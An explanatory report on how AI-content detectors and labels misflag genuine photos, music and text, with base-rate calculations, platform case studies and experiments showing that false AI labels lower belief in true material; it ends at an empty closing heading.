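# When AI detectors flag genuine material as fake: effects on trust in real evidence

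## What do content detectors and labels do, and what mistakes can they make?

In May 2024 Instagram put a "Made with AI" tag on light-painting photographs that Eric Paré had taken on the Uyuni salt flats in Bolivia. Paré had also shared a picture of the back of his camera to show that the photographs were not made with AI, PetaPixel reported in *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024).

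Instagram's tag is a content label, a notice that a platform shows beside an item to tell viewers how it was made or to warn them that it may mislead. Platforms adopted these labels as generative AI, software that produces pictures, speech, video and text from a short request, became able to imitate photographs, recordings and human writing convincingly. Lawmakers in the European Union and China now demand them. Many labels rely on a detector, an automated system that judges whether an item is fake or AI-generated. Detectors and labels can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a genuine item that the system flags as fake, as happened to Paré. A false negative is a fake that the system misses.

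### How an item comes to carry a label

The simplest method is to ask the uploader. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn all require people to declare realistic synthetic material that could mislead, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), a study of how users respond to AI labels. But someone who posts a fake in order to deceive has the most reason not to declare it, and people who repost it in good faith don't know there is anything to declare. Self-disclosure can also produce false positives, because a careful photographer who ran an AI noise filter over a real picture may declare it to be sure of following the rules.

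Signed metadata can label a file without leaving the decision to the uploader. Under the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the program that creates or edits a file adds a record of the tool, the author and the editing history, and signs it cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected. The record can also help to prove that a photograph is authentic. However, it is stored alongside the image rather than in its pixels, so a screenshot doesn't copy it. Platforms that don't support the standard may also remove it, so viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing record.

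False positives from metadata are odder, because the metadata is often accurate. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, explains on its help page that a photo editor that uses AI only to change an image's size or colour may leave a signal that the image was edited with AI. The signal correctly records one edit, but viewers take the resulting label to describe the whole picture. *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that Instagram users were still complaining of a similar problem in September 2026, when the label appeared on photographs after they had used an ordinary background remover. The article suggests that the system may have been reading file metadata or traces of processing.

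An invisible watermark is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID, for example, marks images with a pattern that people cannot see but a matching detector can find. The pattern can survive processing that removes metadata. In July 2026 a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell still carried its SynthID mark after passing through screenshots on several platforms, The Next Web reported in *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Höltervennhoff and colleagues knew of no such watermarks in practical use when they wrote, but by the summer of 2026 Google, OpenAI and Meta were all embedding them.

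A watermark detector finds only the watermarks it is built to recognise. The check in Google's chatbot, Gemini, at first recognised only material from Google's own tools, as the company warned users in *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. In October 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a public detector that also covers the tools of Google's industry partners. A forger can still use a generator that embeds no watermark. Heavy editing can also defeat the method. *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* (Vyas and Davis, 2026) reports that Meta's tool verified all 40 of the AI images tested, then missed 55% of them after cropping.

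Watermark detectors should rarely flag real photographs as AI-made, because cameras don't embed AI watermarks. In *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk (2026) writes that fact-checkers therefore treat a SynthID mark as very strong evidence of AI use and read little into its absence. But Schenk found that when he uploaded a second file to the same Gemini chat, the chatbot repeated its verdict on the first, so a real photograph uploaded after an AI picture was labelled AI-made. Google fixed this fault in July 2026. It updated its detector again in October, after the British charity Full Fact (2026) found that the tool had judged five images shared by politicians to be "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. The wording of that verdict also causes trouble, because it covers both complete fabrications and small retouches.

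Where an item has no declaration, metadata or watermark, a detector must judge the item alone. Developers train a machine-learning model on real and generated images until it can recognise the faint traces that generators leave. The model then gives each new image a score, and somebody has to decide which scores count as "AI-generated". *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), an audit of five commercial tools for the ratings company NewsGuard, used a threshold of 50% or more. With a higher threshold, a tool wrongly flags fewer genuine images but misses more fakes. The audit found the same trade-off between tools, as the two that cleared every real photograph also did worst at catching images that AI had heavily altered.

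Detectors that rely on this kind of inference miss fakes mainly when the images come from generators not included in their training data, or when someone has deliberately altered the images to evade detection. They also flag genuine photographs that happen to look synthetic. The chief executive of ZeroGPT, one of the audited tools, told Blachez and colleagues that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can all cause this mistake, and that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features.

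*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, a review by Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), separates provenance, which is evidence of where an item came from, from detection, which is a judgement on whether it looks fake. Declarations, metadata and watermarks are all provenance. They fail mostly by going missing, so the absence of an AI label should carry less weight than its presence. No such rule of thumb applies to detectors that infer origin from appearance. Users need to know how often a detector flags genuine items and how often it misses fakes before they can interpret either result.

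### Was AI used, is the record authentic, is the claim true?

A viewer who sees an AI label may conclude that someone used AI, that the item is not an authentic record of an event, or that the claim in the post is false. These are separate conclusions, and the evidence behind most AI labels is directly relevant only to the first.

Material can be authentic even if AI was used to edit it, because editing is a matter of degree. Gazis and colleagues describe a scale that runs from colour correction and cropping, through erasing a banner or slimming a crowd, to face swaps and cloned voices. A phone that sharpens a photograph with AI has used AI, but the photograph still records what stood in front of the lens. A fabrication can also be made without AI. In January 2026 the White House posted a doctored image of an activist crying. When The Intercept (2026) ran it through Google's check, the first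 result was that Google's AI tools had manipulated the image, and a later result was that they had not. The contradiction is a serious fault in the tool, but neither result would make the image a reliable record, since a person could also have doctored it with ordinary editing software.

Detectors disagree about how much AI editing makes a photograph fake. Blachez and colleagues used AI tools to improve the lighting and blur background clutter in 15 real news photographs, then tested the results on five detectors, which flagged between 27% and 93% of them. The co-founder of ScamAI, the strictest of the five, defended its approach by saying that any AI filter on a real image counts as manipulation. Such a flag correctly identifies AI use, but it is arguably a false positive if the question is authenticity, because the photograph still shows what happened. A detector's accuracy figure therefore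 means little unless its publisher specifies whether the test measured AI use or authenticity.

Identifying an image as AI-generated or genuine does not establish whether the claim attached to it is true. On 16 May 2026 supporters of Unite the Kingdom held a march, and social media users illustrated it with a picture of a crowd. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* reports that the picture had been online since at least February and carried a SynthID watermark. Anyone who posted it with the words "there was a march on 16 May" made a true claim with an AI image. Other users wrongly insisted that it showed a Shakira concert on Copacabana Beach on 2 May. If someone had captioned a genuine photograph of that concert as the march, the claim would have been false, but even a perfect AI detector would not have flagged the photograph.

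Most false claims that fact-checkers handle don't involve AI. AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). Fact-checkers choose their cases, so this figure doesn't measure the share across the internet, but it suggests that even perfect AI labelling would not affect about three-quarters of Full Fact's workload.

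Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran a survey of 1,354 people that paired both human-made and AI-generated images with true and false claims. The survey extends an earlier experiment that showed participants only misleading AI images. That experiment could not measure how a label affects a true claim with an AI-generated illustration or a false claim with a real photograph.

### Labels about process and labels about harm

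The wording of a label affects what viewers conclude from it. Platforms use process labels, such as "AI-generated" or "Made with AI", to tell viewers how an item was made, and harm labels, such as "manipulated" or "false information", to warn them that it may mislead. In research by Epstein and colleagues, summarised by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants correctly associated "AI generated" with AI content, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to deceive.

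Any of the labelling methods can support a process label, but a harm label requires someone to judge the claim or the motive. A detector cannot do this from the pixels alone, because a parody and a forgery may be the same image. Mistakes in process labels misdescribe a photographer's method, while those in harm labels call the photographer's honesty into question.

In practice, people can read a label about how an image was made as a claim that the image is fake. The tag on Paré's pictures concerned only process, yet PetaPixel complained that it undermined him by suggesting he had fabricated them.

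### Why people lean on labels

Viewers have good reason to want help identifying AI-generated images. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Das found that US adults recognised images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

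In other studies, people's accuracy varies with the pictures and the viewers. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, a Microsoft study by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, reports that players of an online quiz were right 62% of the time over some 287,000 judgements. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 users sorted real photographs from Midjourney images with 54% accuracy. The experimenters had picked difficult cases, and users spent only 7.3 seconds on each picture, so the figure probably understates what a patient viewer could do. Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, describes research on earlier generators in which accuracy rose with viewing time and the complexity of the scene. But people scrolling through a feed seldom study a picture for long.

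Participants in that research correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real ones, so they mistook about one real photograph in four for a fake. People also seem to overestimate their ability to tell the difference. TechSpot reports that an Australian study tested 125 people on AI-generated and real faces, including 36 "super recognizers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Ordinary participants scored only slightly above chance and the super recognizers did barely better, yet both groups were overconfident. Viewers like these have little basis for recognising when a label is wrong.

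### The four groups

Items fall into four groups, according to whether they are genuine and whether they carry a label.

| | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | False positive, such as Paré's photographs | Correct silence, such as an ordinary news photograph |
| Fake | Correct flag, such as an AI hoax with an intact watermark | False negative, such as a cropped AI image that the detector misses |

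The same system can make both kinds of error. When Meta introduced its AI labels, it labeled real photographs as AI-generated and left many AI images unlabeled, according to heise online's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated*.

Labels do the most direct damage when they mark genuine material as fake, because viewers may stop believing it and anyone it embarrasses gains an excuse to deny it. Platforms intend labels for fakes, but a label on a fake works only as long as viewers still trust labels after seeing some that were wrong.

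Labels may also change how people see unlabelled items. Viewers might assume that a platform that labels fakes would have labelled any fake they see, and so trust unlabelled items more, including fakes that went undetected. Or the warnings might make them wary of everything. Genuine, unlabelled items, probably the largest group on most platforms, would then lose credibility even though no detector had misjudged them.

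## How often is genuine material flagged as fake?

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of genuine items that it flags as fake. To judge whether a flagged item is fake, a viewer needs to know the detector's precision, which is the share of flagged items that really are fake. Precision can be poor even when the false-positive rate is very low, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the items checked.

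### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine items, and a platform runs it on a million posts, 2% of them fake. The pool then holds 20,000 fakes and 980,000 genuine posts. The detector flags 18,000 of the fakes and 9,800 of the genuine posts, so its precision is 18,000 out of 27,800, or 65%. About one flag in three falls on a genuine post, although the detector leaves 99% of genuine posts alone. With other base rates the same detector gives very different results:

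| Share of the million that is fake | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% | 200 |
| 2% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% | 2,000 |
| 40% | 360,000 | 6,000 | 98% | 40,000 |

When the share of fakes drops from 2% to 0.2%, the number of wrong flags barely changes, because nearly everything in both pools is genuine. The number of right flags falls tenfold, so wrong flags far outnumber them.

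If *s* is the share of fakes that a detector catches, *f* its false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, then precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The rule is easier to apply as odds, because a flag multiplies the odds that an item is fake by *s*/*f*, which is 90 here. With 2% fakes, a flag raises the odds from 1:49 to 90:49. A flag from this detector is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about 1.1% of the pool is fake.

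The share of fakes among the items a detector passes also depends on how common fakes are in the pool. If 2% of the pool is fake, about 0.2% of the passed items are fake. If 40% is fake, the figure is 6%. A flag is therefore more reliable where fakes are common, and a pass is less reliable.

Some pools of material have a high base rate of AI-generated content. Deezer, a French music-streaming service, was receiving 60,000 AI-generated tracks a day in January 2026, around 39% of its daily intake, according to Mixmag's *Deezer says it has demonetised 85% of all AI-generated music*. The detector above would have a precision of about 97% on Full Fact's hand-picked cases, nearly a quarter of which were AI-generated. The base rate across a whole social network is much harder to establish, because anyone who measures it with a detector must first know how often that detector errs.

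A detector's flags can also become less reliable when it is used on a different pool of material. Deezer (2026) puts the accuracy of its own detector at 99.8%. If the remaining 0.2% error applies equally to AI and human tracks, the detector would wrongly flag about 190 human tracks a day among Deezer's daily uploads, and more than 99% of its flags would be right. In June 2026 the company opened the detector to the public, to check playlists on 20 streaming platforms. On the same assumption, 83% of flags would be right if 1% of playlist tracks were AI-generated, and 33% if 0.1% were. Deezer reports that 43% of the users who switch to it bring AI tracks with them, but that is a share of users, and it includes anyone with even one AI track in a library of thousands.

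### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the operator of the detector above raises its threshold, the score at which it starts to flag items, until it catches 50% of fakes and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine items. In the pool with 2% fakes, the detector now makes 10,000 right flags and 980 wrong ones. Precision rises from 65% to 91%, but 8,000 more fakes get through. In the pool with 0.2% fakes, the detector still makes 998 wrong flags and 1,000 right ones.

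The difficulty is older than generative AI. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council considered whether lie-detector tests could find spies among government employees. Its report imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. An index of 0.90 means that the test would score a randomly chosen spy as more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The council worked out the results at two thresholds:

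| | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Threshold set to spare loyal employees | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 5% |

At the first setting, investigators would have to look into about 1,600 people to find eight spies. At the second, they would have to look into only 41 people, but eight spies would pass the test. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it for security screening.

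Better detectors ease the trade-off, but they must be very accurate when fakes are rare. If 0.2% of items are fake and a detector catches 90% of fakes, it can wrongly flag no more than about one genuine item in 5,000 for 90% of its flags to be right.

### What tests have measured

The calculation needs a catch rate and a false-positive rate, and many published figures don't include both. Deezer's announcement gives only one accuracy figure. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* counts items on which users saw or clicked an "AI info" label, whether or not the label was correct.

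OpenAI reported that a text classifier it released in January 2023 recognised 26% of AI-written passages in a set of difficult English texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. A flag therefore multiplied the odds that a passage was AI-written by slightly less than three. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy. The error rates in the research that Kellogg Insight described also give a ratio of just under three for people judging pictures by eye. If 2% of the items checked were fake, about 94% of the flags from either the classifier or the people would be wrong.

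Newer commercial text detectors are far more accurate. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three of them with an open-source detector on a large collection of passages of many lengths and genres. The commercial tools did better. The best, Pangram, almost never flagged human writing as AI-generated or missed AI-generated text, even when passages were very short or other software had reworded them to escape detection.

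Light editing can cause detectors to flag genuine images. The most lenient tool in the audit by Blachez and colleagues flagged 27% of the retouched news photographs, and these flags count as errors here because the photographs were authentic. If one genuine photograph in ten were retouched this way, and the tool flagged 27% of those, none of the other genuine photographs and 90% of fakes, then in a pool with 2% fakes, about 40% of the images it flagged would be fake.

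The audit used only 15 such photographs, and small tests give little information about low error rates. If a tool correctly clears 50 out of 50 genuine photographs, its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the detector that catches 90% of fakes would have a precision of only 23% in the pool with 2% fakes. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 genuine items with no false flags.

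Several of the best-known tests contain no genuine items because they measure how often detectors miss fakes. Vyas and Davis's cropping test for Reuters used only pictures from Meta's generator, Muse Image, cut to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta had promised on its website that the detector could identify cropped pictures. After the test, the company replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the watermark's signal. Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be a great leap from zero.

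Platforms miss many fakes too. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Missing more fakes lowers precision even if the number of wrong flags stays the same. If the detector in the base-rate example caught only 45% of fakes, its precision with 2% fakes would drop from 65% to 48%.

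### The genuine material that detectors flag most

Boisvert (2026) reports in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, drawing on coverage by Digital Music News, that wrong flags in music fall mostly on electronic genres. Drum machines, sequencers, synthetic sounds and altered vocals all attract flags, as do whole genres such as darkwave and post-punk. The detectors estimate a probability from features of the sound, without information about how it was made. Some of the flagged tracks date from the 1980s, before music generators of the present kind existed, so the base rate of AI-generated music among such recordings is zero and every flag on them is wrong, however accurate the detector.

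A wrong flag can get a song removed as well as mislabeled. Wieduwilt reports in *Real artist's song flagged as AI and deleted from Apple Music* that the independent artist JKLN wrote, produced, recorded and mixed "I Need U" herself. Her distributor, Ditto Music, flagged it as AI-generated and pulled it from iTunes, Apple Music, TikTok and Instagram, although Spotify kept it. Wieduwilt's account relies on JKLN's own statement. Boisvert adds that independent platforms such as Bandcamp ban AI music, and that small labels and distributors often rely on automated detectors, so emerging musicians face the greatest risk.

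Among writers, people working in a second language are the best-documented victims of false flags. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays, but they classified essays by American schoolchildren almost perfectly. The detectors relied largely on how predictable the wording was, and people with smaller vocabularies write more predictably. These tools are now old, and the better ones that Jabarian and Imas tested may not have the same bias.

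The essays also show that detectors can make the same mistakes. All seven flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays, or 20%. If their mistakes had been independent, all seven would have flagged about 3% at most. In the pool with 0.2% fakes, a flag from one 90-to-1 detector is right 15% of the time, and matching flags from two independent ones would be right 94% of the time. But if both detectors treat plain prose, or synthesisers, as a sign of AI, the second flag adds little.

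An average rate can therefore hide a much higher rate for some people. A false-positive rate of 1% across a music catalogue could mean 10% in one of ten equally sized genres and zero in the rest. A producer who released 12 tracks in that genre in a year would have a 72% chance of at least one being wrongly flagged, assuming each track independently had a 10% chance.

The photographs wrongly flagged as AI-made are usually real pictures that someone has edited slightly. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) showed an Istanbul street scene that Instagram labeled after the photographer removed a speck of dust with Generative Fill, an AI tool in Adobe Photoshop. In September 2024, Meta promised to make its label better reflect how much AI had gone into a picture and to soften it for real photographs adjusted with AI features, as PetaPixel's *Instagram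 is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) reported. Yet the complaints about background removers that gen-ai.news described came two years later, when some AI-generated pictures still carried no label.

On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that Instagram and Facebook will limit the reach of realistic AI-generated material that its creator has not declared, and will stop recommending accounts that repeatedly fail to declare it, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. Minimally edited images need no label, but that exemption is hard to apply with a signal that shows only that an AI tool was used on the file. Instagram warned that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects the wider enforcement to produce more false positives.

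Creators who think Meta has made a mistake can ask for a review, or they can get their reach back by declaring that they used AI. A photographer with a genuine picture therefore has some reason to falsely declare AI use, particularly if reviews are slow. If Meta counted such declarations as confirmed detections, its records would understate its false-positive rate.

### Why a benchmark rate may not hold in use

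Developers usually measure error rates on clean files they chose in advance. Chandra and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, from fakes and genuine items that had circulated on social media and on a platform where users submit suspicious files. They rated open-source detectors with the same kind of index that the polygraph report used. The index was 45% lower for images, 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than on earlier benchmarks. A lower index means that the detectors' scores for fakes and genuine items overlap more, so no threshold can bring both error rates back to their earlier levels.

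The choice of genuine items matters as much as the choice of fakes. *The AI music arms race* (2025) uses a data set of 20,000 generated tracks and 10,000 human ones. On that mixture, the detector from the base-rate example would have a precision of more than 99%, but that figure would not apply to a streaming service with few AI tracks. The human tracks come from the Million Song Dataset, which dates from 2011, so a detector could do well on them and still wrongly flag human music made in the production styles of the 2020s.

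Errors can also arise after the detector has run. The fault that Schenk found in Gemini worked in both directions, so an AI video uploaded after a real one was not flagged. He confirmed this in four separate chats, using photographs and videos in both orders. Each time, the screen showed that Gemini was contacting the detection tool, so users had no sign of a fault. Schenk suspected that the problem lay in the connection between the chatbot and the detector. If he was right, laboratory tests of the watermark detector alone would not have revealed it.

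The five politicians' images that Full Fact investigated in October 2026 are harder to interpret, because the evidence that they were genuine is the word of the people who posted them. A politician may not know that an aide or a phone app retouched a picture with AI, and the verdict "made or edited" would then be literally correct. Google updated the tool after the investigation, which makes a real fault more likely. Even if all five images were genuine, they would not give an error rate without a count of the genuine images the tool cleared.

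Google receives about a million verification requests a day, according to BriefTea's *Real or AI?*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. At that scale, even a tiny rate of false flags would matter. If half of the requests concerned genuine items and the detector wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of those, it would label about 50 genuine items as fake every day.

### Asking a chatbot

Many people now check an image by asking a chatbot about it. When users ask Gemini whether a picture is AI-generated, it checks for a SynthID watermark and also applies "its own reasoning", according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. A language model's impression of a picture is much weaker evidence than a watermark, and users may not be able to tell the two apart when an answer combines them.

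The largest recent trial comes from Full Fact (2026). From February, its reporters took claims they were about to debunk, wrote a neutral question about each, and put it to three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. According to Full Fact's published list, the chatbots accepted fabricated, edited or staged material as real in 19 cases and assigned real footage to the wrong place, date or event in another 11. They called real footage AI-generated in only two cases, both involving the same clip of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates.

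Full Fact's test doesn't show that chatbots seldom reject genuine material. It used claims that Full Fact had already found to be false or misleading, so the chatbots had few chances to make that mistake. The published account also doesn't give the total number of questions, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate. People had shared the market-fire clip with a false caption, so a user who heard that it was AI-generated would have been right to distrust the post but wrong about the footage. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the false claim that the clip was AI-generated after Full Fact had published its article. In an earlier case, Grok said that a video of a "Unite the Kingdom" rally, shared by London's Metropolitan Police, showed an anti-lockdown protest in 2020. Grok didn't call the video AI-generated, but its error still discredited genuine footage.

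Google and OpenAI objected to the method. Google said that Full Fact used outdated models through a channel for developers, and that its own retest on the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI said that the trial did not reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that using links to posts instead of the image or video files affected the results. These are fair reasons not to apply the findings directly to the current consumer apps. But Full Fact chose several models because nobody outside the companies can tell which version a given user gets. Google also ran its retest only after Full Fact contacted it, when the debunking articles were already online.

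Consumer products have made similar mistakes. *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), by the charity Full Fact, describes searches for stills from misleading videos using Google's picture-search tool. The AI summaries failed to recognise that at least ten of the clips were misleading. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews* reports that, after a knife attack on a train near Huntingdon in England, the same tool described a fake picture as a still from a BBC news report, without any evidence.

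## What happens to belief in a genuine item once it is labelled fake or AI-generated?

Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested the effect of wrongly labelling a genuine video as false. They showed Dutch adults a short, unaltered video that the European Commission had posted on YouTube in 2019, in which Frans Timmermans, one of its members, talked about the Green Deal, the EU's climate programme. Only about 3,000 people had watched it on YouTube. After the video, some participants saw a made-up fact-check that called it false.

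### A false accusation against a real video

The experiment had two waves, three days apart, and 788 people completed both. Everyone watched the video in the first wave. One group then read a fact-check saying that it contained inaccurate claims, possibly by honest mistake. Another group read a fact-check saying that it was a deepfake, in which AI had made Timmermans appear to say things he hadn't said, and that the climate lobby was behind it. Two more groups each read one of these fact-checks only in the second wave, and a control group read neither.

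Falsely accusing the video of being inaccurate or a deepfake made it less credible. In a pretest with 108 people, its average rating on a scale from 1 to 7 was 4.37 among those who saw no fact-check, 3.84 after the accusation of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the deepfake accusation. Credibility also fell in the main experiment, and the drop was still there three days later. Participants who read the accusation only on the third day marked the video down more than those who had read it straight away.

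The size of the effect in the main experiment is uncertain. In the first wave, three groups watched the video and read nothing, yet two of them differed significantly in how credible they found it. People who read the deepfake accusation gave significantly lower ratings than two of these three groups, and those who read the milder accusation gave lower ratings than all three. The direction of the effect is clearer because it was the same in the pretest and both waves.

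In the pretest, participants rated the milder fact-check, which alleged inaccuracy, as more credible (4.04) than the one alleging a deepfake (3.30). Yet both lowered the video's credibility score by about the same amount. Hameleers and Marquart suggest that any accusation may make people reconsider something they had taken on trust. If so, a label can reduce belief in a genuine item even when many viewers doubt the label. But the two accusations may also have weakened different beliefs. The video's score averaged answers to five statements, so doubts about the speech and doubts about the recording could have produced similar averages.

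The damage was greatest among viewers who thought climate change was urgent, the people most inclined to agree with Timmermans. This difference appeared only in the first wave. Hameleers and Marquart had predicted the opposite, because people usually accept corrections that suit their views. Viewers who distrusted the message from the start may have had less belief to lose. The fact-check format may also have made the accusation more effective, since a fact-check looks more impartial than a denial by the person on the recording.

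### The tainted truth effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that a misleading account of an event can distort an eyewitness's memory of it. Warning the witness that the account was unreliable helps, but the witness may then also reject details that the account got right. This is called the tainted truth effect. Hameleers and Marquart drew on an American experiment that tested it with political news.

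In April 2017, 434 US adults watched a four-minute recording of three speeches in the House of Representatives. After some unrelated questions, they read one of three versions of a news article about the speeches: a vague summary, an accurate report of 20 details, or a report with 11 of those 20 details wrong. Half of the readers of each version then saw a warning that some of the information in the article was inaccurate. Everyone then took a test on the 20 details as the speakers had given them.

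For people who had read the accurate report, the warning was a false positive. Without it, they answered 72% to 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 59% for people who had read only the vague summary. With it, they answered about 70% correctly and chose "none of the answers are correct" for 15% of the questions instead of 7%. The warning made them discard information they had seen in the recording and read again in an accurate article.

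The false warning caused a modest loss among readers of the accurate report, and the evidence for it is not especially strong. The loss was 8.4 percentage points on the nine details that the researchers never altered and 4.9 points on the other eleven. The 4.9-point loss could have been chance, although the loss across all 20 details was statistically significant. The researchers also excluded 115 of the 549 people who started, mostly because they had not watched the whole video or had barely looked at the article.

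Among people who had read the report with errors in it, the same warning raised scores on the altered details from 46% to 52%, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance. That gain was about as large as the loss caused by an unjustified warning. If those figures held elsewhere, roughly half of a system's warnings would have to be justified before its readers remembered more on balance. A detector with 15% precision, as in the earlier base-rate example, would leave them worse off.

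The warning also lowered the credibility of the article it named by about 0.6 of a point on a five-point scale, but it had no significant effect on the credibility of the original recording.

### What "AI-generated" does to true headlines

Labels such as "AI-generated" are about how an item was made, not whether it is true, but many readers still take them into account when they judge its accuracy.

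Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in total. In the first, 1,976 Americans saw 16 news stories laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true. People had written half of the headlines, and ChatGPT had written the rest from the same articles. Participants rated either the accuracy of each headline or their willingness to share it, on a six-point scale. One group saw no labels, a second saw AI labels on every AI-written headline, and a third saw them on only half of the AI-written headlines. A fourth saw deliberately unreliable AI labels, placed on half of the AI-written headlines and half of the human-written ones. The last group saw the label "false" on every false headline.

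Correctly labelling a headline as AI-generated reduced its rating by 0.17 of a point. Mistakenly labelling a human-written headline as AI-generated reduced its rating by 0.12 to 0.20, depending on the comparison group. The reduction was similar for true and false headlines, so the label did not help readers tell them apart. The label "false" reduced ratings by 0.56 of a point, more than three times as much as a correct AI label, so participants did not treat "AI-generated" as a synonym for "false".

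Without labels, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones. Wrongly labelling a true headline as AI-generated removes between a tenth and a seventh of that gap, so it would still look considerably more accurate than an unlabelled false headline. Altay and Gilardi also found no change in participants' trust in news or in journalists.

Their second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, examined why the label causes doubt. Before seeing the headlines, some participants read one of three definitions of "AI-generated": AI had only polished a journalist's text, AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, or AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label had no significant effect on people who read either of the first two definitions. Among people given no definition, it caused about as much doubt as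 among those told that AI had done everything.

Readers who see an AI label without an explanation apparently assume the most extreme use of AI. This matters for people such as the photographer whose Istanbul street scene received Instagram's label after he removed a speck of dust. If viewers of photographs make the same assumption as readers of headlines, a label correctly applied for a tiny edit would reduce belief in the picture as much as a label on a complete invention. Altay and Gilardi tested only text, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues also put wrong labels on images, to see whether people keep relying on labels that are sometimes wrong.

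The penalty also appears with full articles and a more representative sample. Most experiments on labels use volunteers from online panels, who may know more about AI than the public does. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) surveyed 3,861 British adults whom a polling company had recruited from randomly selected addresses. The participants read an article about universal basic income on a page that looked like the BBC News website. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". That half rated the article's accuracy 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale than the other half did.

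Half of the participants first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI, which reduced the label's penalty by 0.16 of a point. Wang and colleagues had expected the explanation to increase it. The figures imply a penalty of about a quarter of a point without the explanation and less than a tenth of a point with it. Part of the doubt may therefore come from unfamiliarity with generative AI. When the survey ran in mid-2024, just over half of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. The penalty could be smaller now that more than a billion people use AI, although familiarity also brings experience of its mistakes.

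In an experiment in China in the spring of 2024, 433 adults each rated eight short science posts in the style of Weibo, a social network similar to X. GPT-4 had written all eight. Four were correct, and four repeated rumours about food safety or disease that an official website had refuted. Some of the posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

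The notice lowered the credibility of correct posts by 0.21 of a point on a five-point scale, a penalty of the same order as the British one, but raised the credibility of false posts by 0.71. Without the notice, participants rated correct posts 0.84 of a point above false ones. With it, they showed no measurable ability to tell true posts from false, rating false posts 0.09 above correct ones, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

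The researchers had predicted that the notice would help people tell true posts from false ones. They suggest that Chinese readers, who tend to view AI favourably, take machine output to be objective, which helps false claims that sound factual. They also suggest that correct posts suffer because readers think of AI as cold and poor at explaining things. A simpler explanation is that the notice led people to judge the source instead of the text. The labelled posts all had the same source, which would account for their ratings converging.

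Eight posts are too few to establish that the label makes false posts more credible. This boost was larger for food safety, at about a full point among people with average attitudes to AI. Among participants who disliked AI, the boost was smaller and correct posts lost more credibility. The sample was also young and educated, with half of the participants in their twenties and 85% holding at least a bachelor's degree. Altay and Gilardi found no such boost in a larger experiment with twice as many stories. Labels reduced belief in correct material in the American, British and Chinese experiments, so that effect is much better supported than the boost to false material.

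### When a language model calls true news false

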